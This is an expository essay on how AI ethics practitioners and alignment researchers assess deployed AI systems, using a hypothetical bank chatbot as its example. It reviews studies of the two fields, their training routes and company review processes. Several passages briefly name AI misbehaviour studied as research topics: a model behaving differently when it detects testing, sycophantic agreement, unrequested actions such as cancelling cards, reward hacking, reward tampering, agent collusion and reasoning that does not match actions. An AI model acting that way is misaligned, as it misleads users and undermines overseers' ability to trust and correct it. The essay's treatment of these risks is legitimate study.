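# How AI ethics practitioners and alignment researchers assess deployed AI systems

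## What the two occupations are and what they assess

AI ethics practitioners and alignment researchers both examine commercial AI products for harm. An AI ethics practitioner, or responsible AI practitioner, works to find and reduce the harm a product does to its users and other people it affects. An alignment researcher studies whether AI models act as their developers intend. The term here also includes safety researchers who measure dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone break into a computer network.

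A bank might put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. It would license the chatbot's language model from a developer, write a page of instructions for it, connect it to the bank's help pages, and let it look up balances and cancel lost cards.

An ethics practitioner would probably start with the customers. Does the chatbot answer people writing in a second language as well as it answers native speakers? When it gets a fee wrong, who bears the loss, and can the customer reach someone to correct it? What happens to customers' messages, which may well mention a divorce or an illness? She might also ask whether the bank should use a chatbot for some of these conversations at all.

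An alignment researcher would probably start with the model. They would check whether it keeps to the bank's instructions when a customer tries to talk it out of them, whether it agrees with customers who are wrong, and whether it ever cancels a card without being asked. They would also check what it could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards, and whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

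The two lists overlap. For example, a made-up answer about an overdraft fee belongs on both, though the ethics practitioner will want to know which customers it hurts, and the alignment researcher why the model produced it.

### From a test result to a finding about a product

The bank's customers use a deployed system, which consists of a model together with its interface, its safeguards, its users and the setting in which they use it. Suppose the developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud. The bank's chatbot may do worse because the bank has instructed it to be as helpful as possible about moving money, or better because the bank screens messages before the model receives them. The refusal rate also has no bearing on whether the help page about overdrafts is two years out of date.

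In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for this mistake of assessing a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They focus on developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and leave aside companies that, like the bank, only deploy somebody else's model. But they also want assessments of particular deployments, and they argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They add that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and software and users change their habits.

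Even a test run on the right system can have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. If the bank scores its chatbot for "fairness" by counting insulting words, a perfect score doesn't show whether customers with foreign names get worse advice. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) heard safety and ethics researchers, including several with technical backgrounds, describe this problem in their own literature. The interviewees thought that computational methods struggle to capture what harm to people means in practice, and one complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

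People in both fields use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. An evaluation is one or more tests that measure what a model or system does under given conditions. An audit is an assessment against a stated standard, with a reported finding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines external audits more strictly, requiring the auditor to have formal access to the system and reach a determination, such as pass or fail. By that definition, a researcher who sends ten thousand questions to a bank's public chatbot has run an evaluation but not an audit, though many people would call it an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan that catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near this work, describes AI audits as "poorly defined". Without a clear definition, it is difficult to check a company's claim that it has been audited.

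Assessments also differ in who carries them out. The developer's own staff carry out first-party assessments, contractors paid by the developer carry out second-party assessments, and outsiders independent of the developer carry out third-party assessments. Definitions of a third party vary. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, defines a third party as having no contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want third-party auditors to have deep access to confidential information, which they note developers typically grant by contract. Those auditors might therefore not qualify as third parties under the stricter definition.

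Costanza-Chock, who worked on the field scan, described the trade-off in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*. Insiders should in theory do an excellent job, but they don't tell the public what they find. Contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders publish their findings but have the least access.

### Where the two fields come from

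*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape one another. Bo and colleagues say the field gained momentum when systems in real use began to cause harms that people could see and document. In one well-known early example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the accuracy of commercial gender-classification software differed between groups of people. The field's two main conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), both date from 2018. Researchers in this tradition tend to attribute a system's failures to the society and institutions around it as much as to its code, and to ask whose interests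 its objective serves.

Bristow and colleagues trace alignment research to control theory problems from the mid-twentieth century. Its more recent founders are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned this concern into an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the agenda as five problems: unwanted side effects, systems that collect their reward without doing the job ("reward hacking"), supervision of work too large for people to check, safe exploration, and inputs unlike the training data. Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, strongly influenced what the field worked on. Critics have long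 complained that its ties to the movement made the field homogeneous and left it with little to say about AI's effects on society. Bo and colleagues say the field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

### How separate the two groups are

In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who retells the story, thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but less than one might wish. In a post excerpted by the trade publication OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "schism" because it implies that the two communities were once a single whole.

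Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by their papers. They then linked every two people who had written a paper together, and 83.1% of these links were between people in the same field.

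The divide may be less deep than it sounds, because the field labels come from the same papers as the links between researchers. Two people who write a paper together both take on its keywords, so they will tend to land in the same field even if neither cares which field the other belongs to. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and the real one was clearly more divided. But shuffling also removes the similarity that co-authors get from their joint papers, so the comparison cannot distinguish a preference for one's own field from a side effect of the labelling.

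Then there are the people in between. Among authors with at least two papers, 51.0% count as "mixed", 27.0% as purely safety and 22.0% as purely ethics. The 83.1% seems to have no place for the mixed half. The study puts the share of safety researchers' collaborations that stay within safety at 73.5%, and the matching share for ethics at 68.2%. If those are the only two groups, then for every 100 collaborations across the divide there are about 277 inside safety and 214 inside ethics, and

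$$\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}\approx 83.1\%,$$

which is the published figure. So the mixed authors have apparently either gone to one side or dropped out. (The 51.0% is soft too. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so a single paper about explaining refused loans could count as mixed.)

The study's most dramatic claim, which Roytburg and Miller kept in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But their results count authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, and with the labels shuffled at random the figure is still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from anything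 specific to ethics and safety.

The remaining gap between the two fields is modest. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Such chains connect 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% within ethics. By this measure, a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers, which would be unexpected if the two fields were isolated from each other.

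Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the topics of AI ethics and safety papers. Their ethics collection holds 1,770 papers, the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, plus some individual researchers. One of the two authors read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

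Some concerns turned up almost entirely on one side:

| | Mostly in the ethics papers | Mostly in the safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | no way to contest an automated decision; management of workers by algorithm; data collection without consent; unequal environmental costs | tampering with a model's reward signal; collusion between AI agents; systems that improve themselves; stated reasoning that does not match what the model did | opaque systems; unreliable benchmarks; weak governance; undisclosed training data; malicious use |
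| Remedies | work with affected people; study and reduction of bias | monitoring of a model's written reasoning; analysis of its internal circuits | learning people's values and preferences; resistance to attack; explanation methods |

The two fields have different purposes for some items in the shared column. Both want to explain what a model does, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a failure, while safety researchers mostly want them to prevent the failure. For the bank's chatbot, ethics researchers would want an explanation that the customer can dispute, and safety researchers would want one that warns engineers in time to act.

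Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two collections grew more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They suggest that researchers may simply be using the same AI tools to write their abstracts.

This study, like the co-authorship one, sorts papers into two fields before measuring how the fields differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assume a binary for practical reasons. They deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and seems the most likely place to find people who do both. Neither study counts product assessments, so both miss a reviewer at the bank who tests chatbots all year and publishes nothing, and both may include a student who proves a theorem about fairness metrics but has never examined a product.

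Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is wrong about the people. In the stereotypes they reject, the ethics camp cares only about present social harms and dismisses AI progress as hype, while the alignment camp cares only about extinction and regards every problem as technical. They argue that real people disagree on many questions at once, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of catastrophe. A given answer to one of these questions may be more common in one camp than in the other, but many people hold a combination of views that fits neither stereotype. Security professionals, regulators and open-source developers belong to neither camp.

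Other researchers have also found two categories too few. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 researchers they surveyed into four areas: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science students, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers and concluded that safety alone looks more like a "trading zone" between universities, companies and non-profits than a unified field. However, the students picked the papers by hand, and commenters objected that 200 was too few.

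Bristow and colleagues accept that the groups differ. They suggest that the groups quarrel partly because they disagree about probability. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues also think the groups' values differ, with one prioritizing protection of the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other attending first to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Their evidence is mostly press articles, blogs and social media posts, which are better for showing that some people don't fit the stereotypes than for estimating how many. Still, a person who finds the loss-of-control scenario far-fetched can want to know whether the bank's chatbot cancels cards without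 being asked, and the chatbot's worse answers to immigrants can be noticed by someone who worries about extinction.

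## Training and routes into the work

No particular degree or examination leads into either occupation. Ethics practitioners usually come from another job and learn most of the work by doing it. Alignment researchers tend to come from machine learning, and hundreds of people have entered the field through a paid fellowship of about three months.

### The jobs that employers advertise

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied the ethics jobs through advertisements. They collected 94 between March 2020 and March 2022, from three job sites and several mailing lists, and kept the 79 that came from companies or non-profits and involved putting AI ethics into practice. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Most of the jobs fell into seven roles:

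| Role | Advertisements | Interviews | What employers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Usually a PhD in computer science or a related field |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | A PhD in just over half of the advertisements, plus some programming |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Usually a bachelor's degree in a quantitative field, preferably more |
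| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Experience of building software and machine-learning systems |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Mainly industry experience; sometimes a bachelor's degree, usually technical |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Experience of leading teams; a degree in only one advertisement |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Knowledge of law and regulation; no particular degree |

The rest included data ethicists, dataset leads and an interface designer. (The published counts add up to 78 advertisements and 15 interviews, so there is a slip or a double count somewhere.)

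The first row mixes the two occupations because Rismani and Moon grouped safety and alignment jobs with jobs in fairness, privacy and explanation. When employers mentioned AI ethics experience for these jobs, they often listed it as preferred rather than required.

In job advertisements, employers who wanted a manager with a degree mostly wanted a technical one. All five managers interviewed had at least a master's degree, but most had studied subjects like philosophy, media studies or policy, and had learned AI ethics by reading and by joining the community around it. Employers also tended to ask for skills from several disciplines, whereas the interviewees had usually specialised in one or two and learned to work with people from the others. They described themselves as translators. Someone needs to notice, for example, when a lawyer and a statistician mean quite different things by "fairness".

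All the advertisements were in English, for jobs in North America and Europe, and the last of them appeared before the release of ChatGPT. Three years later, the entry routes were still not much clearer. *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), from the British technology trade association techUK, describes practitioners who come from law, philosophy, compliance and computer science, and employers who have little guidance on which credentials show real expertise. It reports a comparison with privacy work twenty years ago, before that field had defined career paths.

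### Learning on the job

Few engineers will have studied AI ethics at university. A review of nearly 200 AI and machine learning courses found an ethics topic on only 12% of the syllabuses. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) cite that figure in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* and ask how people learn instead. They interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had made training materials for practitioners.

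Most of the practitioners had learned at work, and many had taught themselves. They searched their company's internal pages, read papers and books on algorithmic bias, and followed academics on Twitter. They worried about the quality of what they found, and one wished for an "authorized dealer of information". Several were teaching their colleagues while still learning the subject.

The training materials leaned heavily towards computation. Common topics included disaggregated testing, which means reporting a system's results separately for each group of people instead of as one average, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Educators chose such topics partly to appeal to engineers and partly because they are easier to mark. An instructor can check whether a student calculated an error rate correctly, but has no answer sheet for whether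 the student compared the right groups. One educator had students remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The educator worried that students would conclude that linear algebra can solve gender bias, but also thought that without such an exercise they might not care about the subject.

Other courses taught the company's own review procedure or how to use a particular toolkit. Participants said they rarely got help working alongside affected communities or raising a concern with a manager. Their employers wanted the training to be short. One educator described an exercise designed to take 45 minutes to an hour, and another suggested a five-minute video.

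These interviews probably make practitioners look keener than they are. The researchers, all of whom had worked in an industry research group, recruited partly through their own contacts and only took practitioners with some experience of responsible AI, which excluded people who had never sought out the subject. But the bias in the training materials seems harder to dismiss, since the people who made them complained about it themselves. A reviewer who learned this way could probably tell the bank how often its chatbot misquotes fees in each language, but she might have no idea how to find the customers who gave up asking.

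### A course built around practical cases

In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), Prégent and Grinbaum try to teach how to move from noticing a problem to acting on it. They cite a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris in which respondents had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures and wanted practical exercises, realistic cases and concrete tools.

The course teaches trainees to identify the ethical issues in a project, match each issue to one of seven requirements from a European Commission checklist, choose measures to address the issues, and find places where the requirements conflict. In one exercise, a passenger leaves a self-driving taxi at an airport with his medication in the boot. The app fails to open the boot and the taxi drives off. A remote operator can see this but doesn't send the taxi back, and the company files the suitcase as a "lost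 item". Trainees have to work out what went wrong and pick at most eight measures from a long list, which forces them to set priorities. They also have to consider side effects. For example, an audit log makes it easier to hold someone to account but records more about the passengers.

Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026. The attendance figures add up to 432 people, but 250 of them were engineering students at a single event in France, and only 15 were in the session for working AI researchers and engineers. Nobody measured what the participants learned. The pilots show that people can get through the exercises in three hours, but not whether they do better work afterwards.

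The trainers observed informally that, given the same case, participants with legal training quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often began with discrimination and well-being. Technical participants sometimes found one salient technical problem and spent most of their time on it. Those in the reviewer's role sometimes marked dozens of issues or measures as urgent, with little thought for what was feasible. If this pattern holds outside the classroom, two competent reviewers could examine the bank's chatbot and list quite different problems simply because one had studied law and the other engineering.

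### Routes into alignment research

The longer route is a degree in computer science or machine learning, often a PhD, followed by a research job at a laboratory or an organisation that evaluates models. In Rismani and Moon's data, the closest match to alignment hiring is the technical researcher jobs, and most of those employers wanted a PhD. But a research manager told them that a computer science PhD wasn't essential. The manager looked for people who had run a research agenda, could write software and could explain difficult ideas.

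A technical researcher who spoke to Bo and colleagues suspected that people in AI safety are somewhat prejudiced against universities, because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. That attitude allows for other routes into the field, of which fellowships are the best documented.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a non-profit research fellowship. Its summer 2026 programme ran for twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London and remotely. Each fellow got a mentor, a research manager, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The mentors include staff of organisations that fellows may hope to join, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, and the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research.

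By its own count, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years when it opened applications for a summer cohort. According to *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of its alumni data, a cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is growing fast and is moving to three fellowships a year, with its first autumn cohort running from 28 September to 4 December 2026. If every cohort has 120 fellows, MATS will take in about 360 a year, not far short of its total for the first four years.

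MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups, though another MATS announcement limits both figures to alumni who finished before 2025. The first figure also covers more than alignment research, since MATS trains people in security and governance too. Neither figure shows how many alumni would have found such jobs without MATS, which may be quite a lot, since they were keen enough to apply.

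The alumni surveys don't settle that question. The 2025 survey had 123 voluntary respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, includes some alumni who had gone back to their PhDs and a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Three were working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful.

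New MATS fellows learn to carry out a research project under supervision, and MATS counts more than 150 papers by its fellows. This prepares them well to design tests of models, but it probably gives them less practice in the work that employers wanted from ethics managers, such as persuading a product team to change its plans.

### Licences, examinations and codes of conduct

Neither occupation has a licence, a required examination or a code of conduct that binds everyone who does the work, though some laws set conditions for auditors. techUK names several bodies that could act as a professional regulator, including the engineering association IEEE and the computing societies ACM and BCS. Practitioners who join ACM or BCS agree to follow its code, but they don't need to be members to do the job and could keep doing it if expelled.

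*Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft from the European standards body CEN, is meant as the basis for a certification scheme. It lists eleven competences, from handling stakeholders to ethics-based auditing, and describes ethicists as "advisors rather than judges", who leave the final decision to the organisation's leaders. The draft sets no levels of proficiency, so a certifier would still have to decide how much auditing skill is enough. CEN has scheduled publication for July 2027 and may change the text before then.

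There seems to be no equivalent for alignment researchers. The people who choose fellows and hire researchers act as gatekeepers, and they can at least read a candidate's papers. Someone hiring an ethics practitioner often has less work to read, because much of it happens in internal meetings and reviews. In either case, an outsider can learn very little from a job title about whether the person who assessed a product was competent to do it.

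### How training affects what people accept as evidence

A survey by Bo and colleagues offers some evidence that researchers prefer the methods they know. They asked their 93 respondents to rate ways of studying four risks from AI. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For each respondent and risk, they subtracted the rating of methods without people from the rating of methods with people, so a positive gap means the respondent thought studies with people were more useful.

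The gap was smaller among technical researchers than among sociotechnical researchers, who study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. The estimated difference was 0.32 points (β = −0.32, p = .017). Governance researchers fell in between, although their difference from the sociotechnical group could be chance (p = .084). All groups saw less advantage in studies with people when a risk was lower or further off. Adding up the published estimates gives the expected gap for each risk:

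| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (higher risk, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (higher risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of skills (lower risk, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| The fourth risk (lower risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The difference between the columns is the same in every row because the statistical model assumes it is. Even so, the disagreement looks milder in the table than in Bo and colleagues' conclusion that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" studies with people. By these estimates, technical researchers prefer such studies for biased decisions, are close to indifferent in the next two cases, and prefer other methods only in the last. "Undervalue" also implies that the sociotechnical researchers are right, when they could just as well be overrating the methods they trained in.

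Some doubts about studies with people are reasonable. Even a governance researcher called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a technical researcher pointed out that developers update their models too often for human studies to keep up. Other objections seem to come more from unfamiliarity with the methods. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and a sociotechnical interviewee complained about having to explain that ten careful interviews can teach you a lot.

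The survey answers about obstacles are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9 and a preference for existing data at 1.7, compared with 0.87 and 0.71 for sociotechnical researchers. Shortages of time, money and participants affected all the groups about equally, so smaller budgets probably don't explain technical researchers' greater reluctance. Training is a plausible cause, though people who dislike messy human data may also choose technical subjects.

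Supervisors and colleagues can discourage researchers from working with human subjects. One student's mentors opposed it. Another student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups did, so they have fewer chances to learn unfamiliar methods from colleagues. Bo and colleagues think the safety fellowships are similarly narrow and suggest adding tracks for research with people.

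Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and 71% of respondents worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about company staff who assess products. The "technical" category is also broader than alignment, since it can include someone who designs fairness metrics, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues expect the true gap to be larger, because the people most sceptical of human studies were the least likely to take part. They may well be right, but they have no data on those who didn't.

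Cost gives everyone, whatever their training, a reason to avoid studies with people. One interviewee estimated that a study of human–AI interaction would have cost $300,000, and another put a computational paper at under $1,000. These are two people's guesses about very different projects, and the first was a neuroscience study that never ran because the researcher lost a grant. Interviewing bank customers would surely cost far less, but recruiting them would still take time, and respondents ranked lack of time above lack of money as an obstacle. A team that has to report on the bank's chatbot by the end of the month may well use a language model to simulate the customers.

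## What each group is asked to decide inside a company

In most companies, neither group decides whether a product launches. Ethics practitioners advise the people who own the product, and alignment researchers report to senior leaders. But some large AI developers have written rules in advance for which test results require them to add safeguards or hold a model back. Alignment researchers at those companies can cite these rules, while most ethics practitioners have no similar rules to cite.

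### From proposal to release

The bank's chatbot would start as a proposal from a product manager, who decides what the team builds and when it ships. An ethics practitioner probably has the most influence at this point. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues report that reviews went well when teams asked for them at the design stage, because they could still change the project. But teams often asked for a review after training a model, when any serious objection would delay the launch.

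The company that develops the underlying model has to begin its safety work earlier, because a model can do damage before anyone buys it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for their own work, and finally customers get it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording doesn't specify how often either happens.

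Ethics reviews vary more between companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at US technology companies. Some of these companies required a review before release, while at others the ethics staff had to look for product teams willing to work with them.

| | When they enter | What they produce | Who receives it | Power over the launch |
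|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics practitioner, no required review | When a product team agrees, often late | Measurements and advice | The product team | Persuasion |
| Ethics practitioner, required review | At checkpoints before release | An assessment and a list of changes | The product team and senior leaders | Can insist on some changes; the product team usually has the last word |
| Alignment researcher at OpenAI | During training | Test results and evidence for a safety review | The Safety Advisory Group and company leaders | Some results trigger a written rule; leaders decide |

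The last row relies on what OpenAI has published about itself, while the first two rely on anonymous interviews in which people could complain freely. This difference in sources may explain some of the contrast.

### What ethics teams can get changed

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered their time on top of their official jobs. They most often described companies that acted only under outside pressure. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

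Most of these interviewees hoped that companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature. Discussions at a workshop on the early findings led to a recommendation that people at every level of a company should have veto power.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including, for contrast, four who worked in machine learning without an ethics role. By then, many companies had published ethical principles and hired specialists. The specialists they interviewed described what sociologists call decoupling, where a company's stated policy, its daily practice and the results have little to do with one another. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Academics had publicly criticised one company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there who worked outside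 the ethics team said he had never needed to consult its fairness specialists because such problems rarely surfaced.

Without a formal way to object, staff had to object personally, at some risk to their careers. One man left the company where he had started the ethics programme. He expected that he would have to act as the whistleblower, without protection, if a serious problem appeared around a launch. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, whose departure from Google had made headlines.

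Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated, but those with the most to lose may have declined, so it's hard to tell how the sample is biased.

The required reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about sound like an improvement. A product team had to submit documents, which could include a risk assessment, performance and fairness measurements, and benchmark comparisons. Ethics staff and senior leaders then formed their own view of the product, and leaders sometimes flagged data that looked cherry-picked. The company required essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer. One interviewee said teams treated the review as another routine step, alongside those for privacy, accessibility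 and security. Such reviews often began as optional and became compulsory once leaders supported them.

Ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before launch got the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The same scientist described a generative AI product for which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as an important selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. On another occasion, the ethics staff had to write their own scripts to collect the product's outputs because nobody had given them a connection that matched what customers used.

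Several interviewees thought product managers *should* make the final decision, because somebody has to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness. That view is reasonable, though people without authority may also find it comfortable to hold.

Ethics staff mostly got changes made by presenting a concern as a legal risk, a product defect or a response to a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One interviewee said that if a lawyer calls something a regulatory requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Companies rarely prioritise a concern that fits none of these descriptions, and Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". At the bank, a chatbot that misquotes fees in Spanish is a defect and perhaps a legal problem too. Ethics staff would find it harder to get the bank to consider whether people in debt should be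 able to talk to a human being.

### Who the product managers think is in charge

Ethics staff tend to see product managers as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 US product managers, who saw themselves more as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible. One described the incentive against stopping to ask: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing."

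If both accounts are accurate, employees can pass a concern around a company without it reaching anyone who feels entitled to act on it. The ethics reviewer takes it to the product manager, who assumes a specialist has already approved the product.

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done red teaming or similar adversarial tests. People whose employers had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to have done such tests, and the abstract says that leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". The figure of 14.44 actually belongs to having a policy, and it is a ratio of odds. For common practices, that distinction matters. Company principles went with 7.06 times the odds of having taken responsible AI training.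 If, say, 25% of people at companies without principles had taken the training, the corresponding share at companies with principles would be

$$\frac{7.06\times(0.25/0.75)}{1+7.06\times(0.25/0.75)}\approx 70\%,$$

which is under three times as many.

Companies that write policies probably also hire testers, so the policy may be only part of the explanation. Fewer than half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Smith and colleagues classify delaying a launch as something that needs the company's backing. This is plausible, but delay wasn't one of the eight practices in their survey.

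*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, conducted in August and September 2024. The respondents were mainly in ordinary development roles and were recruited through the survey platform Prolific and online forums. In this sample, product managers and requirements analysts (who work out what a system has to do) often led the risk and impact assessments, so the person who assesses the bank's chatbot for harm may well have a bonus that depends on launching it. Developers checked a model's outputs and its performance across different populations, while security staff concentrated on encryption and access. Familiarity with ethics principles varied more within roles than between them, so job titles are a poor guide here too.

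*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners and provides the broadest evidence of progress. In the early studies, practitioners improvised fairness tests, often after a public incident. From 2023 onwards, researchers increasingly found dedicated roles, established procedures and performance targets for good documentation. Practitioners still worried that the paperwork would become a compliance exercise, and organisational support remained uneven.

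Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they have some stake in how the industry looks. The evidence they reviewed is mostly what people say about their own workplaces, since 106 of the studies used interviews, three used workplace observation, and only two used controlled experiments. I expect interviews to be decent evidence that a company has a review procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure changes what the company releases.

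### How a safety framework turns a test result into a decision

One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed used to recommend fairness tools to engineers, who would ask him what score they had to reach: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. For dangerous capabilities, some developers have tried to give a clear answer in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties those capabilities to required safeguards.

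OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five tests for deciding which capabilities to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes.

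Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

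Both steps involve judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at the Critical cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. No test score shows exactly when a model can do that. Someone must also decide how much safety is enough.

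OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

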